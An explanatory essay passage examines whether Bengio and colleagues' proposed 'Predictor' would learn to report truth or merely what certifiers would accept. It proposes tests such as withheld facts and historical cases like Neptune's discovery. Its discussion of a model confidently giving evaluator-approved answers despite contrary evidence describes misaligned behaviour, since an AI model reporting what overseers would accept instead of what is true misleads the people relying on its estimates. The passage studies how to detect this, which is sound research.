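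How much this matters depends on whether the Predictor stays uncertain about the meaning of the factual form. Suppose a false statement has a 5% chance of being true on the evidence, but a 95% chance that certifiers would accept it. If the Predictor gives equal weight to the two meanings, "this is true" and "certifiers would accept this", its answer is 50%, or "unknown". If it gives 99% of the weight to the second meaning, its answer is 94%. With a cutoff of 90% for "true", putting about 6% of the weight on the first, intended meaning is enough to prevent a confident mistake.

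Under Bengio and colleagues' definition, an accurate Predictor must not confidently rule out the intended meaning unless the data prove it wrong. An ideal Bayesian with a broad prior would probably meet this modest requirement, but a trained network might not. Networks usually settle on one way of fitting their data, and the certified facts would not penalize a network for settling on the wrong one.

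A Predictor can also be too cautious to be useful. One that gave every statement a probability of 50% would never fail the test above. In a subject with no certified facts, "unknown" might be the honest answer to most questions. That could be acceptable for a system that blocks risky actions, but it would be of little use to someone with a question about tax law.

### Results that would count against the idea

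Bengio and colleagues propose asking about the same statement in both forms. The Predictor would estimate whether X is true and, separately, whether people would say X. If the forms have their intended meanings, the answers should follow a pattern like this:

| Statement | Probability that it is true | Probability that people would say it |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar truth | High | High |
| Popular misconception | Low | High |
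| Surprising truth | High | Low |

If the two columns rose and fell together even for misconceptions, the factual form would have become just a report of what people say. This test can't fully separate truth from what certifiers would accept, because good certifiers also reject popular misconceptions.

They also suggest checking whether answers stay the same when experimenters paraphrase or translate a statement, and whether answers to related statements are logically consistent. A Predictor that gave both a claim and its negation a probability of 90% would fail. But a Predictor that consistently reported prevailing opinion could pass, so passing these tests is weaker evidence than failing them. In his talk, Bengio says he can't completely rule out drift in the meaning of the hidden variables. He suggests comparing their meanings with those an ordinary language model would give. That could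 reveal gross drift, but the ordinary model learned its meanings from the same human writing, so the comparison isn't fully independent.

Their most informative proposal is to test the factual form on kinds of statements that appeared in training mostly as claims. Experimenters could go further and withhold every certified fact about chemistry, for example, from the training data while keeping what people wrote about the subject. They would then ask the Predictor about the withheld facts.

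Overall accuracy would be a poor measure of success. Suppose most sources are right about 900 of 1,000 withheld facts. A Predictor that had learned only the prevailing opinion would score 90% and get the other 100 wrong. Confident correct answers on those 100 would be good evidence of carry-over. Answers of "unknown" would fit Bengio's promise of caution but would show that the Predictor had learned little about chemistry from the certified facts. Confidently repeating the sources' mistakes would count against both the promise and the premise that facts are the best explanation of claims. Comparing the results with those of a second Predictor, trained without the truth of each claim as a hidden variable, would show whether that requirement made the difference.

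To separate truth from what certifiers would accept, experimenters need statements that the certifiers got wrong or couldn't judge, and some can be found in history. Friedl and colleagues describe how astronomers inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in September 1846, about one degree from the predicted position. Experimenters could train a Predictor only on records from before a certain date, then test it on questions that later measurements settled. If it confidently gave the answer that certifiers of the time accepted, despite contrary evidence in those records, it would have learned to report what certifiers accept instead of what is true.

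Such tests can cover only questions that someone has answered. Bengio and colleagues also want the Predictor to estimate things nobody can observe directly, such as what a person intends, and experimenters would have no withheld facts to check those estimates against.
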